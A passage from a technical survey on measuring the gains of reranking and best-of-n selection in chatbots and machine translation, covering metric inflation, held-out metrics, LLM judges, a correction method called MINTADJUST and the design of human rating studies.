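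The Athena result is informative because it compares two rankers inside the same chatbot. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) reports an average rating of 3.32 for a chatbot that also generates many replies and ranks them. That rating covers the whole system, including several days of technical failures, so it is weak evidence of how well the ranker works.

### EmoStance: which measures depend on the scorer

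Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, present a system that chooses replies by their emotional tone. Four large language models picked an emoji for each utterance in a set of conversations, and the researchers grouped the emoji into nine clusters. At each turn, the system predicts which mixture of clusters would suit the next reply, which the researchers call its orientation. It steers a language model towards that orientation and samples four candidates. A scorer then estimates the orientation of each candidate, and the system sends the one that minimises

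D(intended orientation, candidate's orientation) + η × (length penalty)

where D is the cross-entropy between the two mixtures, η is a weight and the length penalty is optional.

In the table, macro-F1 measures how often the reply's main cluster matches the target's, with equal weight for each cluster.

| Measure | One reply | Best of four | Depends on the scorer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro-F1 against the intended orientation | 0.42 | 0.63 | Yes, and on the target used for selection |
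| Macro-F1 against the recorded reply's orientation | 0.30 | 0.34 | Yes, but with a different target |
| Generic replies | 27% | 16% | No |
| Distinct-2 | 0.49 | 0.58 | No |
| Human preference, leaving out ties | 32% | 68% | No |

The rise from 0.42 to 0.63 shows little except that the selection step works as designed, because the system selected replies for closeness to the intended orientation. Measured against the recorded reply, the rise is only 0.04. That 0.04 can't be treated as the genuine share of the larger gain, because the recorded reply is only one reasonable response. Even when the researchers used the recorded reply's own orientation to steer the model and choose the candidate, macro-F1 reached only 0.44. The 0.04 also isn't fully independent of the selection step, since the same scorer or a related one still judges the chosen reply.

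The generic-reply rate comes from fixed rules that flag stock phrases and replies of four tokens or fewer, not from the scorer. But if the researchers turned on the length penalty, selection may have removed very short replies directly.

Human preference is the best evidence here, and Jin and colleagues treat it that way. In 300 judgements on 100 conversations, people preferred the reranked reply 156 times and the single reply 73 times. The single reply is effectively the random-choice baseline, because it is one draw from the same generator with the same settings, so selection made the replies better. The result doesn't establish that emotional tone was the reason, since people may have disliked the generic replies. Testing a version that picks the least generic of the four candidates would help separate the two explanations.

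A metric can be independent of the scorer and still be a poor measure of quality. On the full test set, EmoStance scored 0.040 on BLEU-2 and the unmodified language model scored 0.017. But people preferred EmoStance in 54% of decided comparisons with that model (95% interval 44–64%). The rules flagged 42% of EmoStance's replies as generic and 2% of the unmodified model's. EmoStance had learned from the dataset's replies, so it probably matched their wording and brevity better, which raises BLEU whether or not readers prefer the result.

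### A separate classifier for evaluation

A developer who can't afford human ratings for every version can train a second classifier and use it only for evaluation. How much this helps depends on why the two classifiers make mistakes.

Suppose each classifier's score is the sum of three independent parts. True quality supplies 30% of the variance, errors learned from the shared training data supply another 30%, and errors peculiar to that classifier supply the remaining 40%. Choosing the best of 15 candidates with the first classifier raises its own score by 1.74 standard deviations. The second classifier's score rises by

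(0.3 + 0.3) × 1.74 = 1.04

and the part that comes from quality is 0.3 × 1.74 = 0.52. The second classifier removes the first one's peculiar errors from the reported gain, but half of the remaining gain is still inflation.

Splitting the training data between the classifiers stops them from memorising the same examples. They will still share errors if the annotators for both halves liked long replies, or if both halves used random replies as the bad examples. To reduce these errors, the developer needs labels from different people, conversations from a different source or bad examples of a different kind.

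Checking replies with a different type of model may not be enough. USR Ret and USR MLM perform different tasks, but Deriu and colleagues trained both on the same conversations. On DailyDialog, copying the conversation scored 0.998 on USR Ret, compared with 0.928 for human replies, and 0.811 on USR MLM, compared with 0.409 for human replies. If a developer had selected replies with one and checked them with the other, copying would still have looked like an improvement. Several scores from a single model provide an even weaker check. Harrison and colleagues found that FED's eight scores, which all come from one language model's probabilities, were very highly correlated.

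ATT would have detected the copying, since it scored copied text below human replies on all three datasets. But on PersonaChat its scores had a slight negative correlation with human ratings, and it gave high scores to strings of swear words. So an evaluator can expose a particular fault in a reranker but be useless for measuring how much the replies have improved.

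## Testing the gain on metrics that took no part in selection

The easiest way to check a reranker's gain is to score the chosen outputs with held-out metrics. The result depends on which metrics the developer picks, because two metrics can both give a high score to the same bad reply. In a useful test, the developer therefore lists every metric that influenced the system, picks held-out metrics that are likely to make different mistakes, compares scores for each output as well as on average, and repeats the comparison on two systems that differ for an unrelated reason. Pombal and colleagues ran this kind of test on translations and found that a second metric was a weaker safeguard than researchers had often assumed.

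### Listing every metric that influenced the system

A metric can influence an output without choosing it. Pombal and colleagues call interference direct when a metric picks among outputs at test time, and indirect when it affects the model's weights, for example by filtering the training data or serving as a reward. Metrics that helped set the pool size or a loss weight also belong on the list of metrics that influenced the output.

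The list can be longer than it first looks. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained translation models by reinforcement learning. Their reward combined MetricX, a learned metric that works with or without a reference, with a score for how well the words of the source and the translation match up. It also used GlotLID, a language-identification program, to penalise translations into the wrong language. The table shows average results for one of their models.

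| Measure | Before | After | Role in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX (0 is best, −25 worst) | −7.42 | −5.40 | Main part of the reward |
| xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET | 64.97 | 71.34 | None |
| spBLEU, BLEU on word fragments | 17.27 | 19.49 | Picked the language pairs to train on |
| Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 57.25 | 67.03 | None |

GlotLID is missing from the table but affects three of its rows. In the tests, Liu and colleagues gave any translation that GlotLID classified as being in the wrong language the lowest possible score on every measure except spBLEU. The model had been trained to pass the same GlotLID check, so part of those three gains may come from that training. Where GlotLID is right, that part is a real improvement. spBLEU was used to choose the language pairs for training but not to reward translations, so its rise of 2.2 points is still good evidence.

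Indirect interference tends to be milder. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by the highest scores on a quality estimator. For English-to-Chinese translation, filtering with CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET, improved all nine metrics they tried, with BLEU rising from 21.7 to 26.2. Such broad agreement is hard to explain without a real improvement. But the results didn't settle which filter was best, because filtering with xCOMET or MetricX gave the best scores on whichever of the two metrics had been the filter.

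### Choosing metrics that make different mistakes

Metrics fall into families, and testing on a second metric from the same family adds little. chrF matches sequences of characters instead of words, but its scores for Chinese translations of the same English sentence had a rank correlation of 0.94 with BLEU's. For a chatbot, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR form one family. COMET, xCOMET, CometKiwi, MetricX and BLEURT form another, since all five are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

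The ordinary correlation between two metrics is a poor guide to whether they share errors. COMET correlated more strongly with chrF (0.67) than with CometKiwi (0.56), but selecting translations by COMET score raised CometKiwi scores and lowered chrF scores.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) shows most clearly how much a shared origin matters, in an experiment with reward models. The team pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. This gave 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. One model picked the best of n replies, and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretrained copy gave the chosen replies clearly higher scores than models from the other copies did, and using larger models didn't close the gap. Two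 models from different copies, given the same 16 candidates, chose different replies as the best more than half the time.

So a held-out reward model should at least start from a different pretrained network, though that isn't enough to remove shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues combined reward models from all five copies, systems optimised for the combined score still overused formulaic answer formats, because every model scored those formats too highly. Their larger evaluation reward model was trained on the same preference data, so they added a judge, PaLM 2, that was not trained on it.

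Simple rules catch some faults that a whole family of metrics misses. Liu and colleagues give an example where the task is to translate an English sentence into Chinese. A Korean translation scored 97.9 on xCOMET, while a Chinese one that repeated itself scored 90.0. MetricX also ranked the Korean higher. A language identifier would reject the Korean translation. Checks for length, repetition and copied input are just as easy to run, and they also work for chatbots.

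*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness during reranking. It used CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 Icelandic translations from general-purpose language models that were weak in Icelandic. In one example, the translation generated without reranking was garbled Icelandic and scored 0.30 on CometKiwi, while the one chosen from 1,024 candidates scored 0.80 and was almost entirely in Chinese. As the pools grew, every neural metric in the test rose steadily, even those that compared the translation with an Icelandic reference. Only BLEU and a variant of chrF fell, and they did so for every model except the largest.

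Competition organisers could enforce some of this separation. Pombal and colleagues suggest dividing metrics into one group for development and another for evaluation, but warn that the groups would rarely be fully separate, because optimising one metric often raises scores on others without any improvement that people notice.

### COMET-based selection from English to Chinese

The central experiment in Pombal and colleagues' study used Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation. The model sampled 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and MBR decoding with COMET chose one. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step.

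| Metric | Greedy | Chosen by COMET | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | +1.16 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | +0.72 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 | +0.68 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | −0.34 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | −3.48 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 | −4.25 |

A developer who checked only xCOMET or MetricX would report that a held-out metric had confirmed the gain, while one who checked only chrF would report that selection had made the translations worse.

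Both could cite the same standard reference. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of translation systems to estimate how often people agree with a metric about which system is better. A COMET difference of 0.94 points corresponds to 90% agreement and one of 1.53 points to 95%, so the 1.16-point gain means people would very probably prefer the translations that COMET chose. But a chrF difference of 3.05 points also corresponds to 90%, so the 3.48-point fall means they would very probably prefer the greedy translations. These conversions work only when neither metric has influenced the outputs, so they don't apply here, where COMET chose the translations.

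The fall in BLEURT is the least stable result, though it looks like the most telling because BLEURT is neural and so closer to COMET. With 50 candidates instead of 20, BLEURT fell by only 0.01, and with a 70-billion-parameter version of the model it rose by 0.01. It also rose in the other three language directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, including by 0.99 points from English to German. In all of these tests, COMET rose and chrF and BLEU fell.

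Comparing with greedy decoding instead of a random choice among the samples mixes the effect of sampling with the effect of selection. A sampled translation usually includes some less probable words, so it tends to match a reference less well than the greedy one. When Pombal and colleagues used chrF to choose among the 20 samples, the chrF score was 43.45, only slightly above the greedy 43.23. The average sample probably scored well below that. If so, some of the chrF loss comes from sampling and not from COMET's choices, and selection raised COMET by more than 1.16 points.

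Tan and colleagues did use a single random sample as their baseline. In English-to-Chinese translation with a 7-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of eight samples raised BLEU from 35.2 to 35.8, while the best of 1,024 scored 35.4. Their model and selection method differed from the other study's, so this result doesn't show that the chrF loss there was harmless. But it is a reason for developers to report a random-choice baseline as well as greedy decoding.

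### Comparing outputs one at a time

Averages hide which outputs moved. For each input i, a developer can calculate two differences between the chosen output and the baseline's:

aᵢ = change in the optimised metric

bᵢ = change in the held-out metric

Each output then falls into one of four groups: both scores rose, both fell, only the optimised metric rose, or only the held-out metric rose.

Pombal and colleagues compared how COMET and chrF changed between two pairs of systems. The first pair was the 7-billion-parameter model with and without COMET-based selection. The second was the 70-billion and 7-billion models, both with greedy decoding, so no metric influenced their output. Between the two greedy models, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of the translations. With selection, they did so on about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell on about 33%.

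The drop from 70% to 63% is modest, and the two metrics still agreed on most sentences. The lopsided disagreement is the stronger sign, because ordinary noise between two metrics should produce disagreements in both directions. If 63% agree and 33% disagree in COMET's favour, only about 4% are left to disagree in chrF's favour.

The second sign is the value of aᵢ where bᵢ is zero. Among translations whose chrF did not change, COMET-based selection raised COMET by almost 2 points on average, compared with 1.16 overall. Normally, a difference of almost 2 points would mean that people preferred the better-scoring system about 95% of the time. A developer can estimate this offset by fitting a straight line to the points (bᵢ, aᵢ) and taking its value at bᵢ = 0.

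The comparison pair matters because some offset could be normal for the two metrics. The pair in this study was not ideal, since the two systems were almost equal. The larger model beat the smaller one by only 0.10 on COMET and 0.43 on chrF, so the pair doesn't show how the metrics behave when one system is really better by a full COMET point. For a developer with a choice of models, a better pair would differ in quality by about as much as the reranker's claimed gain.

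Pombal and colleagues also repeated the analysis with human scores in place of chrF. They compared a system that selected with COMET, and separately GPT-4, with four competition entries that hadn't used COMET. COMET scores for the selected translations were again too high for the human scores they received, so the offset was not specific to chrF.

### When a related metric rises and a lexical metric falls

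Selecting outputs with BLEURT inflated their COMET scores, even though COMET took no part in selection, because the two metrics share errors. The average concealed this inflation. COMET fell from 87.22 to 87.06, but it should have fallen further given how much chrF dropped. On individual outputs, BLEURT-based selection produced the same kind of offset between COMET and chrF as COMET-based selection did, though somewhat smaller.

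Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) ran a larger cross-check in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 translations per sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro, used each metric in turn to choose among them, and scored each metric's choices on all the metrics. These are some of their results, averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
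| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Each metric's score is highest for the translations selected with it. A developer who selected with MetricX could report a gain of 3.2 points on xCOMET, which a different group built, or a loss of 0.3 points on COMET, and human raters didn't confirm the improvement. Only selection by chrF improved all five scores in the table, and the gains were small. Kovacs and colleagues also chose translations by their average rank on many metrics, which reduced the bias towards any one of them. But a developer who includes every good metric in that average has none left to hold out for testing.

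A drop in a lexical metric, such as BLEU or chrF, doesn't prove that the translations got worse either. If reranking with a neural metric selects good translations with less predictable wording, they will match the reference less often and score lower. Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may be biased against systems that select with a neural metric, but they leave open how much of the disagreement comes from this bias and how much reflects a real drop in quality.

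The human ratings in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* give some idea of how to interpret such a fall. The study compared four selection methods with plain beam search on four test sets, for 16 comparisons in all. COMET rose in all 16, but human ratings fell in five, so a rise in COMET did not show whether quality had improved. Human ratings rose in all five comparisons where BLEU rose. They fell in all four where BLEU fell by more than two points, though once by only 0.01, and rose in six of the seven with smaller falls in BLEU. From English to Russian, for instance, the best method lowered BLEU from 23.9 to 23.2 and raised the human rating from 3.62 to 3.72 out of 5.

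Sixteen comparisons are too few for a rule about two BLEU points, especially as many of the rating differences are small. But they suggest treating a slight drop in lexical metrics as neutral and a large drop as a reason to read the outputs. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with treating a slight drop as neutral. On average across six well-resourced language pairs, BLEU and chrF stopped rising at 16 to 32 candidates and then dipped slightly. From English to Japanese, human ratings rose by 5 to 23 points out of 100 as the pool went from one candidate to 1,024, though the raters saw only 50 sentences per system. Their Icelandic results also fit the suggestion to read the outputs after a large drop, because the lexical metrics fell a long way and the translations were bad.

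Lexical metrics are least useful for comparing a reranked system with someone else's system. Kocmi and colleagues found that a two-point BLEU gain matched human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, and about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated.

### Language-model judges as selectors and as checks

Pombal and colleagues' Chinese-to-English test of Prometheus 2 also included a second language-model judge, InstructScore, which explains the errors it finds.

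| Chosen by | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |
| Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |

Each judge's score rose sharply on the translations it had chosen, while COMET and chrF fell. The other judge would have been a misleading check, because its score rose slightly in both cases. The experiment had no human ratings, so the falls don't prove that the translations got worse. But COMET and chrF belong to different families and weren't used in either selection, so together they are better evidence than the other judge's score.

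Judges agree partly because language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The risk is greater for a reranker, because if the selecting and checking models both treat the same false claim as true, the first will favor candidates that state it and the second will accept them.

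Adding judges from other companies may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a judge called Jev with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. In 82 of 83 cases in which Jev was confident and wrong, the median verdict of the other three was the same wrong answer. Taking the median of several judges gave no clear gain over the best single judge on any dataset.

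Selecting from a pool is also harder than comparing two outputs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for AI research agents, reports that accuracy dropped when a judge had to find the one correct output among four to seven faulty ones instead of comparing it with one faulty output at a time. Part of this drop occurs because each additional faulty output gives the judge another chance to err. If a judge picks the correct output in 85% of pairwise comparisons and its errors are independent, it would rank that output above all of five faulty ones only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵).

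### Correcting the optimised metric with MINTADJUST

Discarding the optimised metric is wasteful if it's also the best metric available. Pombal and colleagues therefore propose MINTADJUST, which estimates what the metric would have said if it hadn't influenced the output. It needs no human ratings. To correct COMET, it works like this:

1. Take translations of the test set from a system that COMET did not influence, such as the same model with greedy decoding.
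2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics. The main version uses chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. For each language pair, train a regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.
4. Score the translations of every system in the comparison with the other metrics, predict their COMET scores, and average the predictions for each system.

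Suppose greedy translations with a chrF of 40 and a MetricX of 1.3 have an average COMET score of 86.9. COMET-based selection then picks a translation with the same chrF and MetricX but a COMET score of 88.8. The regression model has learned what usually goes with those scores, so it predicts 86.9 and the extra 1.9 points disappear. (These numbers are invented.)

The method can err in both directions. Selecting by COMET also inflates xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, so the prediction will still be somewhat too high. Pombal and colleagues hope that using several metrics will partly dilute the bias of each. But if COMET detects a real improvement that the other metrics miss, the correction removes that improvement as well.

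They tested it on the 2024 WMT competition, where a Tower-v2 system that used COMET for selection came first according to automatic metrics but not according to people. The test measures how well a metric ranks this system against the other entries in 11 language pairs. Soft pairwise accuracy, the main measure, is the average over pairs of systems of

1 − |p_human − p_metric|

where each p is the p-value from a test of whether the first system is better than the second, by human ratings or by the metric. The result is 1 if the metric and the raters are equally sure of the same ranking and 0 if they are completely sure of opposite ones. The strong systems in the last column are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

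| Method | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

Against all systems, the correction made practically no difference on average. It did better than plain COMET in seven language pairs, matched it in two and did worse in two. A large drop for English to Ukrainian, from 0.81 to 0.72, cancelled almost all the gains.

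The margin against strong systems is 0.007, and there the correction was never worse than COMET in any language pair. But that column rests on at most three comparisons per language pair, and more than half of the margin comes from Japanese to Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.27 and the ranking stayed mostly wrong. On individual translations, MINTADJUST agreed with people about which of two was better 49.56% of the time, compared with 49.55% for COMET. Against strong systems the figures were 45.5% and 44.6%. (They are low partly because a metric also has to match the raters' ties.)

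The other rows are more useful to most developers than the correction. Replacing COMET with a single held-out neural metric, which is the usual advice, gave slightly worse rankings than keeping COMET. Against the strong systems, all four neural metrics had exactly the same accuracy in eight of the 11 language pairs, which suggests that they all gave the same rankings with equal confidence. chrF was much worse on average but beat all four in four language pairs: English to Icelandic, English to Japanese, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese. From Japanese to Chinese it scored 0.79, while no neural metric scored above 0.22.

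Training MINTADJUST on translations from all the other systems, and using only metrics that compare with a reference, raised its accuracy against all systems to 0.8656. That is the highest of 18 versions that Pombal and colleagues compared on the same competition data, so the figure is also subject to selection bias. Choosing the version on some language pairs and testing it on the rest would give a fairer estimate.

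## Testing the gain with human raters

Several automatic metrics can all give a bad output a high score, so human raters should also check a reranker's gain. But ratings are expensive and noisy, and a careless study can miss a real gain or show a false one.

### Setting up the comparison

The developer draws a random sample of inputs not used in training or tuning, and runs every system on all of them. For a reranker, it's worth rating three outputs per input: the reranker's choice, the output the system would send without a reranker, and a candidate drawn at random from the pool. Users benefit only if the reranker's choice beats the default output. Comparing the reranker's choice with the random candidate separates the effect of selection from that of the decoding method.

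Raters shouldn't know which system produced which output, because people who expect the new version to be better may rate it higher. The developer also shuffles the outputs separately for each input, so that any habit of favouring the first output isn't mistaken for a difference between systems. People rating a chatbot need to see the conversation so far, and preferably several turns in a row, so that they can notice repeated stock questions.

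If the reranker picks the default output, nobody needs to rate that pair, because the difference is zero. A reranker that changes 60% of the replies and improves those by 0.5 points on average has an overall gain of 0.3 points. WMT's 2025 competition went further and had people rate only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). This is an efficient way to rank systems, but a gain measured on those inputs will probably overstate the average gain on the full test set.

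Raters need a separate question for each quality. Yi and colleagues could see that their reranker had helped engagement much more than coherence only because they asked about both. Translation researchers often use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which professional translators mark each error, its severity and its type, such as accuracy or fluency. A major error usually adds five points and a minor one adds one, so lower totals are better.

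At least some outputs should go to two or more raters, so that the developer can report how well they agree. For choices between options, the usual figure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If two people prefer the same reply 70% of the time and would do so 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.4.

Agreement between raters varies a lot, even in well-run studies. At WMT25, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic, and neither their speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted it. An average can still be useful when agreement is low, but it needs more ratings. Raters can also agree and be wrong, because they can share a bias towards long replies, as metrics can. The WMT25 organisers gave every annotator for a language the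 same one-hour control task, which makes it easier to spot someone unusually strict or careless.

Showing outputs side by side can save money because raters work faster. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100. When they saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. However, annotators who scored the same translation twice were no more consistent with themselves. The average gap between their two scores was 10.5 points when they saw three translations at once and 9.7 when they saw one.

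A translation's position on the screen made little difference to its score. A stronger translation beside it lowered its score very slightly, so it is safest to show the same set of systems on every screen.

### How many ratings are enough

When the same inputs go through both systems, each input gives one difference, the rating of the reranked output minus the rating of the default. If the differences have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their average over n inputs is

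SE = s / √n

The Alexa Prize study had 250 rated interactions. It didn't report s, but if s is 1.2 points, the standard error is 1.2/√250 = 0.076, and the 95% interval extends about 0.15 points either side of the average. The coherence gain of 0.08 then has an interval from −0.07 to 0.23, so the true gain could plausibly be zero or a useful 0.2. The engagement gain of 0.36 has an interval from 0.21 to 0.51, which is entirely above zero.

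It's better to do this calculation before collecting the ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

n = (2.8 × s / gain)²

| True gain (s = 1.2) | Inputs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 1,764 |
| 0.15 | 502 |
| 0.20 | 282 |
| 0.36 | 87 |

A study of 250 inputs can detect gains of about 0.2 points or more. When the difference is small, raters give less information per judgement by choosing between two outputs than by scoring them. Detecting a true preference of 55% to 45% takes about 784 choices, not counting ties.

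Much of the precision comes from using the same inputs for both systems. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the two ratings for an input correlate at 0.4, because some messages are easier to answer than others. The differences between the two ratings then have a standard deviation of 1.2. With different inputs for each system, the effective standard deviation would be 1.56, and the study would need about 420 inputs per system to match the precision of 250 shared ones.

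A developer with a fixed budget should usually rate more inputs rather than give each input to more people. If rater noise makes up half of the variance in the differences, one judgement on each of 250 inputs gives a standard error of 0.076, while two judgements on each of 125 inputs give 0.093. Having a second rater judge perhaps 50 of the 250 inputs is enough for a rough estimate of agreement.

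Selection can inflate human ratings too. Suppose people rate ten equally good versions of a reranker, and the average ratings have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.076. By the same formula as for the best of ten candidates, the best-rated version will look about 1.54 × 0.076 = 0.12 points better than it is. Rating the winner again on new inputs corrects this.

### Gemini translations chosen by one metric or by many

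Kovacs and colleagues had people rate some of the translations from their cross-check of metrics, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro had produced 128 candidates per sentence. The ratings covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. Raters marked errors under MQM, with totals from 0 to 25. The same person rated every version of a given segment, so a strict rater couldn't put any one version at a disadvantage.

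Choosing with MetricX greatly improved the automatic scores. It cut the error measured by MetricX itself from 1.58 to 0.656 and by the reference-free version from 1.16 to 0.557, and it raised the largest CometKiwi model's score from 76.8 to 79.0.

The raters did not generally score translations selected by a single metric above those from greedy decoding, and in four cases they scored them significantly lower: MetricX from Chinese to English, the reference-free MetricX from English to Malayalam, and two regional versions of COMET, one for Swahili and one for Malayalam. The study made about two dozen such comparisons, and fewer than one should be significantly worse by chance at the 5% level. The raters considered the translations chosen by the reference-free MetricX worse than the greedy ones, but six other neural metrics scored them higher.

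Selecting the candidate with the best average rank across many metrics worked. A candidate that two metrics rank first and two others rank 60th loses to one that all four rank tenth. The most successful ensemble combined MetricX, COMET, BLEURT, chrF, BLEU and several other metrics. Over all six language pairs, it beat greedy decoding (p < 0.001), and it had the best human score of any version in every pair except English to Hindi.

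The results by type of text roughly show how noisy the ratings were. The table shows average error points, so lower is better.

| Texts | Greedy | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by COMET | Chosen by the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.90 | 2.81 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
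| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.97 | 2.88 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 3.90 |
| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.45 | 2.06 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.01 | 1.58 |

The ensemble beats greedy decoding in five of the seven rows, but none of those differences is significant on its own. Only the two lower MetricX results, for Chinese reviews and manuals, differ significantly from greedy decoding. A developer who tested only on news would have rejected the ensemble.

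xCOMET took no part in either selection, so it might seem a fair judge between MetricX and the ensemble. But it gave the ensemble's translations 85.2, far above greedy decoding's 82.3 and slightly below the 85.5 for MetricX's choices, which people did not prefer.

chrF did better. It was part of the winning ensemble, but Kovacs and colleagues also tested a version of that ensemble without any metrics that match words or characters. That version lowered chrF by only 1.1 points and had fewer errors than greedy decoding in six of the seven rows. MetricX lowered chrF by 6.9 points.

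### The "out of stock" error

One of the Chinese sentences comes from a customer's account of phoning to ask whether a late parcel had shipped. The seller answers that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. Reranking with either MetricX or xCOMET selected a translation that begins "The seller said that they don't have it in stock yet". A seller might naturally say this, but it isn't in the source.

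| Chosen by | What the seller says | Rater's error points | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 1 | 0.659 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| MetricX and xCOMET | not in stock yet | 11 | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.68 |
| CometKiwi | not ready yet | 0 | 0.264 | 0.998 | 0.73 |
| Reference-free MetricX | hadn't shipped it | 0 | 0.438 | 0.997 | 0.68 |

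MetricX and xCOMET also gave the wrong translation their best scores when they compared it with a human reference. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding is prone to this because a metric such as MetricX doesn't use the source, so candidates that contain the same fluent mistake raise each other's scores.

They also use the example to explain why ensembles help, since COMET and CometKiwi scored the wrong translation lower than the greedy one. But COMET gave the same 0.68 to a translation in which the rater found no errors. The ensemble probably avoided the mistake because its metrics favor different translations, not because any of them detected the error.

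The example also shows the study's main weakness, which is that only one person rated each translation. The rater found nothing wrong with "not ready yet" in CometKiwi's choice, but deducted five points for accuracy from another version that had the seller say the order was "not yet ready", which means the same thing. Such noise mostly averages out over 2,400 segments, and the ensemble's result is strong enough to hold despite it. But without second ratings, agreement between raters can't be measured, and small differences between versions could come from a few people's tastes. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge this and say they couldn't afford more raters.

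### Whether fluent generators explain the result

Kovacs and colleagues point out that human raters in earlier work preferred translations selected with a single metric. In a 2022 experiment, professional translators rated translations between English and German from a conventional translation model with 375 million parameters. The model generated 1,000 samples per sentence, and MBR decoding with BLEURT chose one. From English to German, the average error score fell significantly, from 2.03 with beam search to 1.66 with MBR decoding, even though BLEU also fell, from 34.3 to 25.4.

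Kovacs and colleagues think the difference may come from progress in the generators. They suggest that selecting by a neural metric used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, but that language models now write fluently without it, so the benefit has shrunk and the metric's errors outweigh it. Their human ratings fit the claim that generators have improved. In the older experiment, a human translation into German had far fewer errors (0.39 points) than any machine output, while Gemini's greedy translations beat the human references in all six language pairs.

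The types of error match the predicted trade of accuracy for fluency less closely. When MetricX was used to select the output, accuracy errors increased in six of the seven groups of texts, but fluency errors decreased in only three. The clearest case of the trade is the Chinese reviews, where fluency errors fell from 0.51 to 0.22 points and accuracy errors rose from 1.23 to 2.36. In the older experiment, selection with BLEURT reduced both kinds. Wrong or unsuitable terms fell from 151 to 98 and awkward phrasing from 66 to 46. Accuracy errors also fell, with mistranslations dropping from 70 to 58 and omissions from 18 to 7.

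If fluency were the whole explanation, a weaker generator should also gain more from selection. In the 2022 study, however, selection by BLEURT lowered the rating of a model with only 93 million parameters from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6, while the larger model's rating rose from 4.47 to 4.67. A weak generator may not produce enough good candidates to choose from, in which case selection would help most with generators of middling quality.

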